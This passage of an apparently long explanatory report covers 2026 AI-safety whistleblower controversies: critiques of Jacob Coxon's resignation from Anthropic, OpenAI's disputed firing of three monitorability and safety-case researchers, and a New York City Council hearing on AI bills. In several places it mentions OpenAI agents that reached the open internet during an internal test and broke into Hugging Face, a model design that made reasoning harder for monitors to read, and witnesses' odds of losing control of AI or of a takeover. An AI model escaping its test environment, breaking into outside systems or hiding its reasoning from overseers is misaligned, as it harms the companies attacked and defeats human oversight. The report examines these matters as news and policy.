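A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because it tells customers and investors that the technology is extremely powerful. Coxon's equity is irrelevant to this version, and Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, may have had shares too. But Hubinger and Marks also wrote that Anthropic had no plan to control the systems it was trying to build and no reliable way to align the ones it had. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but they would not normally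 pay more for it after hearing that its maker may be unable to control it.

### Doubts about Coxon himself

Some critics pointed out that Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety. He was well placed to see how quickly models were improving, so his statement that progress "is not slowing" deserves some weight. His job gave him much less insight into whether alignment methods work. He doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly, and the best answer is that Hubinger and Marks, who work on alignment, were just as worried.

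His short time at Anthropic is a better objection. The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, reported that he had joined in July, and some critics put his stay at six weeks. Coxon himself said four months, which fits what he said about vesting. He had signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee exactly six weeks before he resigned, so he was there at least that long. Even four months is a short time to get to know a company's culture. He had spent more than two years at OpenAI, so his description of it rested on much more experience, but nobody senior there endorsed it.

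Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. This is slightly unfair, since Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of putting their heads down. But he did not say who would impose the ban, how they would enforce it or what would end it.

The conservative press at first reported the resignation fairly straightforwardly, as Harding did in The Daily Wire. The mood had changed by Thursday, when Bolt (2026) wrote in Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". The complications raised that week were mostly about publicity and money. Sceptics had noticed the Wall Street Journal's timing, and also that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes.

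This shows that Coxon talked to a newspaper before he posted, and perhaps that some people knew what was coming. paddo compared it to an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. The planning rules out the idea that Coxon took fright and quit on impulse, but it is not evidence that what he announced is false.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, made the fullest case against that version. Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who rejects the standard arguments for AI doom, reported that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. According to a conservative think tank's reading of foundation filings, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin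 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are among effective altruism's largest donors. Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip" because the records of who received what no longer seem to be public.

He inferred that Coxon had been worried about AI before working on it, and had taken the jobs to change the companies from inside. The early worry is plausible, but the motive is a guess, based largely on a careers organisation in the same movement recommending that people do this.

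If Coxon did arrive with these fears, his resignation is weaker evidence about what he found at the companies. Someone who becomes alarmed on the job has presumably seen something alarming, but Coxon may have seen nothing that changed his mind. That would not weaken Hubinger's estimate or Marks's account of alignment methods. Goertzel also accepted that Coxon was technically strong and that his fear seemed heartfelt. The financial ties do not all favor one side, since Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

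On 24 September, the online publication Pirate Wires made a more serious allegation. It reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third party. One unnamed source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with the resignation. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted a summary of the report on the conservative forum Free Republic, under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

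There is nothing wrong with hiring a firm to handle many interview requests. Falsely denying it would be a problem, because much of Coxon's testimony is his word about what colleagues said and thought. But Pirate Wires relied on anonymous sources, and a firm could have started booking his interviews after he made the denial. The allegation is a reason to be more careful with the few claims that only Coxon can vouch for.

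### Why this resignation spread

Jan Leike's resignation thread in 2024 drew about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Both men had been more senior than Coxon and had worked directly on safety. paddo calculated that Coxon's first post had 28 times Leike's audience and attributed the difference to the colleagues who confirmed the post.

The post already had about half of its eventual 169 million views by Wednesday morning, and Hubinger replied on Wednesday, so something other than agreement from inside Anthropic must have started the story. That agreement probably kept the story going and gave politicians a better reason to take it seriously.

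The break-ins that summer may help explain the response to Coxon's warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced theirs about a week apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported the resignation against this background and mentioned a similar case at Meta. In 2024, Leike had asked people to worry about systems that did not yet exist. When Coxon wrote that AI would soon be able to hack anything, his readers could remember recent news of AI systems hacking companies, and Marks cited the same events in support.

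Lichtenberg emphasised the growing hostility towards data centres, which polls suggested had become a majority view in February and March 2026. In the first quarter of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. Many of the objectors were worried about electricity bills rather than extinction, but they were presumably more willing than before to believe damaging claims about AI companies. This theory does not easily explain why Sharma's letter, which appeared just as opinion was turning, got less than a hundredth of Coxon's audience.

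Coxon's wording probably helped. Sharma had warned of several connected crises, and Leike had complained about computing power and company priorities. Coxon said that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that the development of AI did not look very different from "Terminator". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that fear sells because it is the simplest story, and that Coxon had walked into a "powder keg" without knowing it.

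The reach of Coxon's thread may have been due in large part to luck. Lichtenberg drew on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Arbitrary factors, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour, can start a cascade, and an almost identical post a few months earlier may get little attention. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people who saw the thread doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

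## OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff and the dispute over retaliation

On 1 October 2026, about three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic by choice, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say the company punished them for speaking up about safety and for working with outside researchers, which was part of their jobs. The public evidence does not show who is right. Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI remain in dispute for much the same reasons.

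### A job that involved talking to outsiders

Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how well people can spot bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published a week after their dismissal, the three write that Wang coined the term "pacing", which July's joint letter took up, and that 394 OpenAI employees signed the joint letter. OpenAI had endorsed the joint letter too, so the three probably were not dismissed just for wanting AI development to slow down. Their contacts with other organisations set them apart more.

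After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for the outside researchers. His role was to help them understand material that OpenAI would normally keep secret, so any dispute about his conduct has to be about what he was allowed to share.

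### The phones and the Signal chats

The dispute seems to have started over a separate matter, an article The Information published on 1 September about OpenAI's Astra model. The model reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI apparently thought the information had been leaked and looked for the source. The Wall Street Journal's investigation of what followed, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), described the three dismissed researchers as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

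Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Journal's findings. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood at the time. The team found that some of them had been messaging him, reportedly with disappearing messages turned on. The researchers' letter, which came out two weeks before the Journal's investigation, does not mention phones, Signal or Greenblatt.

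OpenAI had some reason to suspect them. According to the letter, Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, so he knew a lot about the subject of the leak, as did the people who built Astra. The three say they were not the source and do not know who was. They add that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. Their denial is clear, but their argument about motive is weaker, because a researcher who wanted limits might also have hoped publicity would help.

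Disappearing messages can be innocent, since many people who worry about security use them for everything. But an employee who handles sensitive contacts with outsiders has good reason to keep a record, and deleting it destroys the best evidence that he did nothing wrong. OpenAI presumably cannot show what the deleted messages said either, so its case is weak if it inferred a breach mainly from his use of disappearing messages.

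What the messages were about matters more than who received them. Redwood had permission to see records of the break-in, so some contact with its staff was legitimate. That permission is unlikely to have covered Astra's design.

### The two accounts, point by point

OpenAI has explained the dismissals in several short statements. In the first, on 1 October, it accused the three researchers of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it said that a "thorough investigation" had found the violations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers responded in their letter and in posts on X.

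| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once. | The stated reasons are a pretext. |
| Information shared | OpenAI has given no public details. | They shared nothing confidential outside the company and did not leak to The Information. |
| Contact with METR | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. | Korbak says OpenAI told him this was the reason. He replies that "talking to METR was my job". |
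| Balesni's other contacts | OpenAI has given no public details. | He was working on commitments between companies, in discussion with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |
| Wang's access to email | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. | She had been given access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and opened one sensitive message by accident. |
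| Speaking up about safety | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. | Former colleagues are now afraid to speak. |

OpenAI's statements about METR don't fit together well. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Yet OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went "beyond" work with an outside evaluator, and so seemed to accept that some of it happened during that work. This partly supports Korbak, who says that OpenAI verbally gave him METR as the only reason and put nothing in writing. METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment.

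Balesni's account leaves more room for an honest misunderstanding. He was trying to get AI companies to promise not to make their models harder to monitor, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. The letter says he had the "understanding" that senior people supported this work and that he checked in with his managers. But supporting a project is not the same as permitting him to share a particular document. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies leaking any. The letter also mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo. The three believe the rumour rests on a mistake and say nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

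Wang's case should be the easiest to settle. According to the letter, the executive's emails appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them from hers. She could not remove the access herself, and IT had not acted on her request. When she clicked on a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. If that is all that happened, dismissing her was very harsh. OpenAI says all three broke its policies more than once, so it may have had other conduct in mind.

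The two sides also disagree about the rules themselves. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas the letter says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI must have had ordinary confidentiality rules all along, but nobody had yet written down how they applied to an outside team reading its internal records. The three carefully say only that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies "as they then stood", not that he never broke one.

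Publishing the details could reveal the information OpenAI was trying to protect, and employers usually avoid discussing former staff in public. But neither reason explains why OpenAI would not give the three a written account. Balesni invited the company to write to them with specific concerns and predicted that it would not. Meanwhile, OpenAI has told reporters about a pattern of misconduct, which damages the three without giving them anything specific to answer.

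Alex Turner, who had resigned from Google DeepMind in the summer, thought the dismissals plainly contradicted what Altman had said. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) pointed out that Altman had welcomed "employee-like access" for outside evaluators on 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals. All three campaign for AI whistleblowers. A company can consistently welcome outside evaluators and still object when an employee gives them material outside the agreed channel. OpenAI would have contradicted itself if it dismissed Korbak for telling METR what METR was entitled to know, but it has withheld the details needed to judge this. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord that promised outside evaluation, but the timing is probably a coincidence, since the search for the leak had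 apparently begun weeks earlier.

### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter also covered the break-in, including warnings that two employees had reportedly given beforehand.

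The letter also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until someone independent could oversee them.

In their letter, the members called the three "apparent whistleblowers" who had lost their jobs for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description sits awkwardly with the three employees' own defence, because they deny sharing anything confidential and say they were doing work the company had given them. An employee cannot easily argue both that she disclosed a danger to outsiders in the public interest and that she shared only what she was allowed to share. The second argument may be accurate, but it invites the duty speech objection that she was only doing her job.

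It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the deadline, though it did answer an earlier letter. According to Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August for more information about their security incidents. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) wrote back that the response was "insufficient" and that OpenAI had failed to release the logs the members had asked for. A letter from individual members is not a subpoena, so OpenAI could decide what to hand over, and it has more excuses to decline questions about three former employees than questions about a break-in.

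### Aschenbrenner and the January dismissal

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team. Silicon UK reported at the time that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking after an internal investigation, but it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner later said that about six months before his dismissal, he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers after removing the confidential information. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports in *OpenAI #8* that when OpenAI explained what it considered confidential, it pointed only to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner had also written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board. He says OpenAI told him the memo was the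 reason he was dismissed rather than warned.

If OpenAI did tell Aschenbrenner this, it is unusually good evidence because it separates the two possible motives. The document alone would have led to a warning, and the memo led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz had seen no denial and thought that, if Aschenbrenner's statements were true, the dismissal sounded like retaliation. But the quotation comes from Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI rarely discusses dismissals, so the lack of a denial is weak confirmation. William Saunders' later testimony about gaps in OpenAI's security makes it more likely that the memo's concerns were justified, but it isn't evidence of why Aschenbrenner was dismissed.

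In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the campaign group Demand Progress that draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Tech Policy Press reports that she denies the accusation and that she was dismissed within weeks of her objections.

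Demand Progress wrote in a press release that OpenAI fired her "after she warned" about the product. The order of events is accurate, but most readers will take "after" to mean "because", especially since the group was using the case to argue for state AI laws.

The executive's case differs from the others because the discrimination OpenAI accused her of has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner and the three researchers over dealings with outsiders that were also part of their safety work, so the same conduct could be a breach of confidence or a service to the public. If an independent investigator found that no discrimination took place, OpenAI's explanation for dismissing her would no longer hold, and retaliation would look much more likely.

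Wang wrote that the three "were not the first" to be pushed out of OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. Several similar cases at one company make retaliation somewhat more plausible, but the same pattern would also appear if safety staff had more sensitive information and more outside contacts than other employees, and so got into more trouble over confidentiality. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treats people in other departments who break the same rules.

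### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Tech Policy Press' article argues that almost nobody could prove that the executive's dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will have noticed. Retaliation is hard to prove partly because employers often have more than one motive. A manager may resent an employee's criticism and then discover that the employee has broken a rule. Whistleblower laws differ in what they offer dismissed employees, but the factual question is usually whether the company would have done the same to someone who broke the rule but never criticised anything. No document records what would have happened in that case, so the best substitute is evidence of a colleague who did something similar and kept their job.

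Confidentiality makes retaliation harder to identify at AI companies than in most workplaces. The designs of frontier models are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments, so OpenAI is entitled to investigate leaks and dismiss the people responsible. Safety researchers are more exposed to accusations of leaking than most staff because they need help from outside experts and often have friends among them. An employer who wanted to get rid of a troublesome safety researcher could probably find a message that disclosed slightly too much, and outsiders would struggle to tell that dismissal from one for a serious leak.

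The employer holds most of the evidence, and staff lose their accounts when they are dismissed. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out straight after the meeting. He could not then retrieve any email in which a manager had approved a conversation with METR. Copying such an email beforehand might have broken the same policy OpenAI accuses him of breaking.

### What evidence would decide the cases

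Different records would settle different disputes:

- **Korbak and Balesni.** OpenAI's written policies, with dates, would show whether the rules were clear when the two men acted. Messages from their managers would show what they had permission to do. Greenblatt and METR could testify about what they received, which matters all the more if the Signal messages are gone.
- **Wang.** IT requests, the time at which she opened the email and her message to the executive would confirm or refute nearly all of her account.
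- **Aschenbrenner.** Notes from the human resources department might show whether anyone connected his dismissal to the security memo. The document he shared would show how much he had taken out.
- **The executive.** The most useful fact would be whether the discrimination complaint came before or after she objected to adult mode. A complaint that came first would count strongly in OpenAI's favour, provided that the company had not already known of her objections.

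Records of the leak investigation would help determine whether each of the three October dismissals was retaliatory. If OpenAI's security team asked everyone who knew about Astra's design to unlock their phones, it was probably just looking for a leak. If it asked only the people who had campaigned for outside scrutiny, that would be strong evidence for the researchers' account.

A court or a congressional committee could demand most of these records, but OpenAI's own oversight bodies could act sooner. The three addressed their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Any of these could ask to see the investigation file and say whether it supports the decision, without publishing the secrets in it.

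### The effect on the staff who remain

The three say that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work openly with outside groups. They are in a position to hear from those colleagues, but they also have a grievance. There seems to be no independent evidence yet, such as a survey or a fall in the number of concerns staff report. Forlini described continuing debate inside OpenAI, which suggests at least some people were still willing to argue. Fear is hard to measure because an employee who decides to say nothing leaves no record of that decision.

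The most likely harm is a narrow one, that outside evaluators would learn less from OpenAI even if it gave them all the formal access it had promised. An OpenAI employee who takes over as METR's contact will know that the previous one lost his job, and that he says it was because of how he communicated with METR. A cautious successor would answer only the questions asked, in writing, after checking with a lawyer.

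OpenAI could reduce this harm without conceding anything about the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues asked it to keep its commitments on outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Chan (2026) quotes the company's view that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust" in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The remaining safety staff could say that they need to trust the company too, and a written rule about what they may tell an evaluator would protect them better than a general assurance that nobody gets dismissed for raising concerns.

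## The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

On 5 October 2026, Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner told a public hearing of the New York City Council about the AI companies they had left. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta then answered questions under oath. OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff four days before the hearing. The council was considering ten bills on AI, including one that would pay whistleblowers.

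### A city takes up AI

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, announced the bills on 25 September, two and a half weeks after Coxon resigned. According to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), Menin used to run the city's consumer protection department and had taught a university course on what cities should do when the federal government fails to act. She complained that New York regulates barber shops and nail salons but hardly regulates AI. The plan carried some legal risk, because President Trump had created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it might sue a city too. Colorado, the task force's first target, weakened its own law five weeks after the suit.

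All 51 members sat as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public archive, lists 106 speakers over ten hours and eight minutes. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported the city's claim that the hearing was the first of its kind in the world. That claim is overstated, since the US Senate heard four insiders under oath in 2024. The hearing was new mainly because the companies had to answer on the same day.

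Menin had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, but none of them came. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) named the people four of the companies sent instead. Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta all work on policy, so they could probably explain their employers' positions better than they could describe what happens in the laboratories. SpaceXAI sent nobody, despite a subpoena.

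### What the three insiders said

Coxon told members that the companies have a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later. His most useful claim, reported in Stan (2026), *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, was that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Coxon had left Anthropic only a month earlier, so he should have known how his colleagues there worked. The claim that AI writes most of the code fits what some Anthropic employees wrote when they signed July's joint letter. The claim about checking is more worrying, because without careful review, AI systems could introduce flaws, by accident or otherwise, into the software that trains and monitors their successors. The companies' code review records would show whether he is right.

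He also said that, on the current path, humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He gave those odds for loss of control, not for extinction. His statement still went further than his resignation thread, which had mostly reported what other people at the companies believed.

Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, had left OpenAI two and a half years before the hearing. He said that AI companies are bad at spotting misaligned systems and getting worse, and that their fixes may turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". He cited the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face that summer after reaching the open internet during an internal test, and said OpenAI took days to find out. Kokotajlo can't have seen this himself. He may have heard it from someone at the company or read it in a published account, and OpenAI's logs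 could show whether it is true. On this point, his time at OpenAI gave him little advantage over a well-informed outsider.

Turner had more first-hand evidence, though he had already published most of it in his resignation essay. He again described the 25-page proposal he had sent to Demis Hassabis to try to prevent Google's Pentagon deal, and said that Google signed before its senior policy staff had finished reviewing it. Readers of the essay had only his word for much of this. Repeating it at the hearing was riskier, because members could ask Google's witness, Friend, whether it was true. Turner also criticised Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded oversight body, and put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". The Pentagon deal is decent evidence about how Google treats internal objections but has very little bearing on that estimate.

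Coxon's and Turner's estimates are more compatible than they look. People could lose control of AI systems without those systems seizing power, so loss of control should be at least as likely as a takeover. But there is no agreed method for estimating either probability, and two people who give similar estimates may do so because they have read the same arguments.

Menin was hardly a neutral examiner of these witnesses. Before the hearing, she said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard", and *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Coxon was coming at her request. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, Associated Press, 2026) describes tough questions for the companies but none for the insiders. Friendly questioning can leave testimony weaker than it could be. If Coxon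 could say which teams had stopped checking code, or Kokotajlo could explain how he knew about the delay at OpenAI, that would be more useful than another estimate.

### What a subpoena changes

Coxon testified voluntarily and in person, while Kokotajlo and Turner appeared remotely under subpoena. A subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, matters a great deal to anyone with a confidentiality agreement. Kokotajlo was still bound by the one he signed when he joined OpenAI, and most people who leave AI companies are in a similar position.

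A witness who testifies voluntarily and reveals confidential information may be breaking a contract, just as if they had told a reporter, unless a whistleblower law protects the disclosure. A witness under subpoena has a much better defence. American courts generally don't let a private contract override a valid order to testify, and many confidentiality agreements make an exception for anything the law requires an employee to disclose. The exception often requires the witness to notify the company first, which gives it time to ask a judge to narrow the questions, or to ask that the witness discuss trade secrets in private.

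Some willing witnesses therefore ask to be subpoenaed, which lawyers call a friendly subpoena. Kokotajlo and Turner may have done this, since both had already criticised their former employers in public.

The protection covers answers to members' questions, and much less clearly covers anything a witness volunteers, so it helps most when members already know what to ask. It also depends on the council's authority to compel testimony, which may not extend to someone who lives in another state. A former employer could argue that a witness who was free to ignore the subpoena testified voluntarily.

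The two subpoenas don't seem to have brought out much that was secret. Turner's story was already in his essay, and OpenAI had disclosed the break-in that Kokotajlo discussed. Coxon, who had no subpoena to protect him, made the most revealing claim about daily work inside the companies.

### How the companies answered

Menin asked each company's representative to quantify the worst-case risk from AI. Dwyer replied, "I don't know," and said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer said OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and that OpenAI was committed to safety.

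Menin was a little unfair, because refusing to invent a number under oath is reasonable when nobody knows how to calculate it. But the size of the risk matters to a council that has to decide how heavily to regulate. It is also hard to see how OpenAI could make an extremely strong case for a model's safety without estimating how likely that case is to be wrong.

Dwyer's answer may prove more useful to campaigners than a percentage would have been, because an OpenAI representative gave them, under oath, a standard they can apply to every model the company trains. The standard looks demanding, given that OpenAI's chief scientist had warned a month earlier that no lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

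The other three representatives could not give a figure either, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), whose counsel also testified. Anthropic's failure to give one was the most striking, since Evan Hubinger had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. But Hubinger's estimate was personal, and Graham was representing a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Graham told the council that getting AI wrong "has real consequences" and that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation", which commits the company to very little.

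Menin also asked whether the companies had liability insurance against a catastrophe, and none of the four could confirm that they did. This was a better question because the companies can look up the yes or no answer, and the price an insurer charges, or its refusal to offer cover, would be an independent opinion about the risk.

Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, according to *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026). An honest answer would have shown members which rule would constrain the companies most.

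### SpaceXAI's late appearance

Menin and the council's general counsel subpoenaed Musk and SpaceXAI on 28 September, but allowed the company to send another representative in Musk's place. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting, says that the company agreed to appear only after the council announced that it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. A council in New York generally needs a court's help to punish someone who ignores a subpoena, so the threat of a lawsuit probably did more to secure the company's agreement than the subpoena itself.

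On 16 October, the council's technology committee heard from SpaceXAI and from Devin Kim, a former employee who says the company fired him after he raised safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. According to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, Kim testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there. Staff records could confirm or refute this fairly easily, once the two sides agreed on what counts as safety training.

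The company's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager in government affairs, testified to being unaware of Kim's dismissal and allegations. This may well have been true, but it left the council with an accusation that SpaceXAI had neither admitted nor denied. This can happen when a subpoena lets a company choose its representative. The committee could have learned more by subpoenaing the staffing records or the manager who dismissed Kim.

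Menin showed the committee that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. This was her strongest evidence that day, and it did not come from an insider. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could investigate the incident.

### The case for dealing with present harms first

EPIC's counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, went to the 5 October hearing with different priorities from the insiders'. EPIC wanted the council to address the AI harms already affecting New Yorkers. It campaigns on issues such as police use of AI, the automated screening and scoring of people, and surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set each customer's price.

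EPIC wrote that the insiders' concerns about careless testing become more urgent as companies build systems with wider effects on privacy, security and safety. Its objection was about where the council should put its effort. The insiders opened the hearing, and EPIC's link to its own testimony starts almost nine hours into the video.

The objection is particularly strong for a city, because New York can stop a local business from using a piece of software but has much less power over how a company in California trains its next model. A council that spends its time on extinction risk may do little about either problem.

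The hearing also addressed current problems. It followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, including at several federal agencies, and some of the ten bills dealt with familiar issues such as deepfakes. Speakers at the follow-up hearing included Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is in a legal dispute with SpaceXAI over explicit images that Grok allegedly made of her without her consent.

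### The reward for whistleblowers and the other nine bills

The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American businesses, responded to all ten bills in written testimony in late October (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber said the city should first consider whether it needed any of the bills, given that the state had recently passed its own AI law, the RAISE Act.

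| Bill number | What it would do | The Chamber's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Require outside validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system in the city, and a "kill switch" that a person operates | Limit it to high-risk uses and drop the approval requirement |
| 2600 | Let New Yorkers sue when a company's weak safeguards lead to malicious use | Opposed |
| 2605 | Pay whistleblowers part of the fines recovered from AI companies | Opposed |
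| 2601 | Make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours | Allow more time to check the facts |
| 504 | Ban unauthorised AI depictions of elected officials | Target actual harms more narrowly |
| 2599 and 2603 | Set rules for chatbots and disclosure | Avoid catching routine software |
| 2604, 2606 and 161 | Apparently cover emergency planning, protection for employees who report dangers, and the effect of AI on city agencies' staff | Supported the first two in general terms |

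The Chamber's response is a fair guide to what Williams had wanted to know, although the Chamber does not speak for the four AI companies that testified. It asked for changes to five of the bills and opposed outright only the two that would give private individuals money for holding AI companies to account.

Menin introduced Bill 2605, which would give people who report violations by AI companies part of any fine the city imposes as a result. BKReader describes the amount only as "a portion". WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* called the scheme a pilot and the first of its kind in the country.

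The reward comes out of a fine, so an employee can earn one only if the company has broken a law. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner would probably have earned nothing from what they told the council, because none of them was mainly alleging that a company had broken the law. The scheme would most help employees who report lawbreaking, whom older employment laws already protect best. It would also do little on its own, because the city has few rules about AI. If the council also passed bills 2601 and 2602, an employee could earn a reward by reporting, for example, that a contractor had hidden a safety incident.

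The Chamber warned that rewards and private lawsuits would encourage speculative litigation. This worry is reasonable for bill 2600 but less convincing for the rewards, because a tipster is paid only if the city recovers a fine. Rewards would, however, make witnesses easier to attack. Coxon was hard to dismiss partly because he had so little to gain from speaking, and a witness who expects a share of a large fine would need documents to be as persuasive. The Chamber supported protecting employees and contractors who report real public safety concerns in good faith, so its disagreement with Menin was more about paying whistleblowers than about protecting them.

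The council was still considering the reward bill on 20 October, and it does not appear to have voted on any of the package's ten bills by early December 2026. It is too early to say that the scheme has failed, because Menin had announced the package only ten weeks earlier and, as speaker, has a lot of influence over what reaches a vote. The council did pass a different technology bill on 12 November, Menin's ban on surveillance pricing, despite opposition from companies such as Uber, according to Tissera (2026) in *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*. This was the first of Menin's technology bills to pass after the hearing, and it dealt with one of the present harms on EPIC's list and needed no testimony from AI insiders.

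## The laws that protect AI whistleblowers, and their gaps

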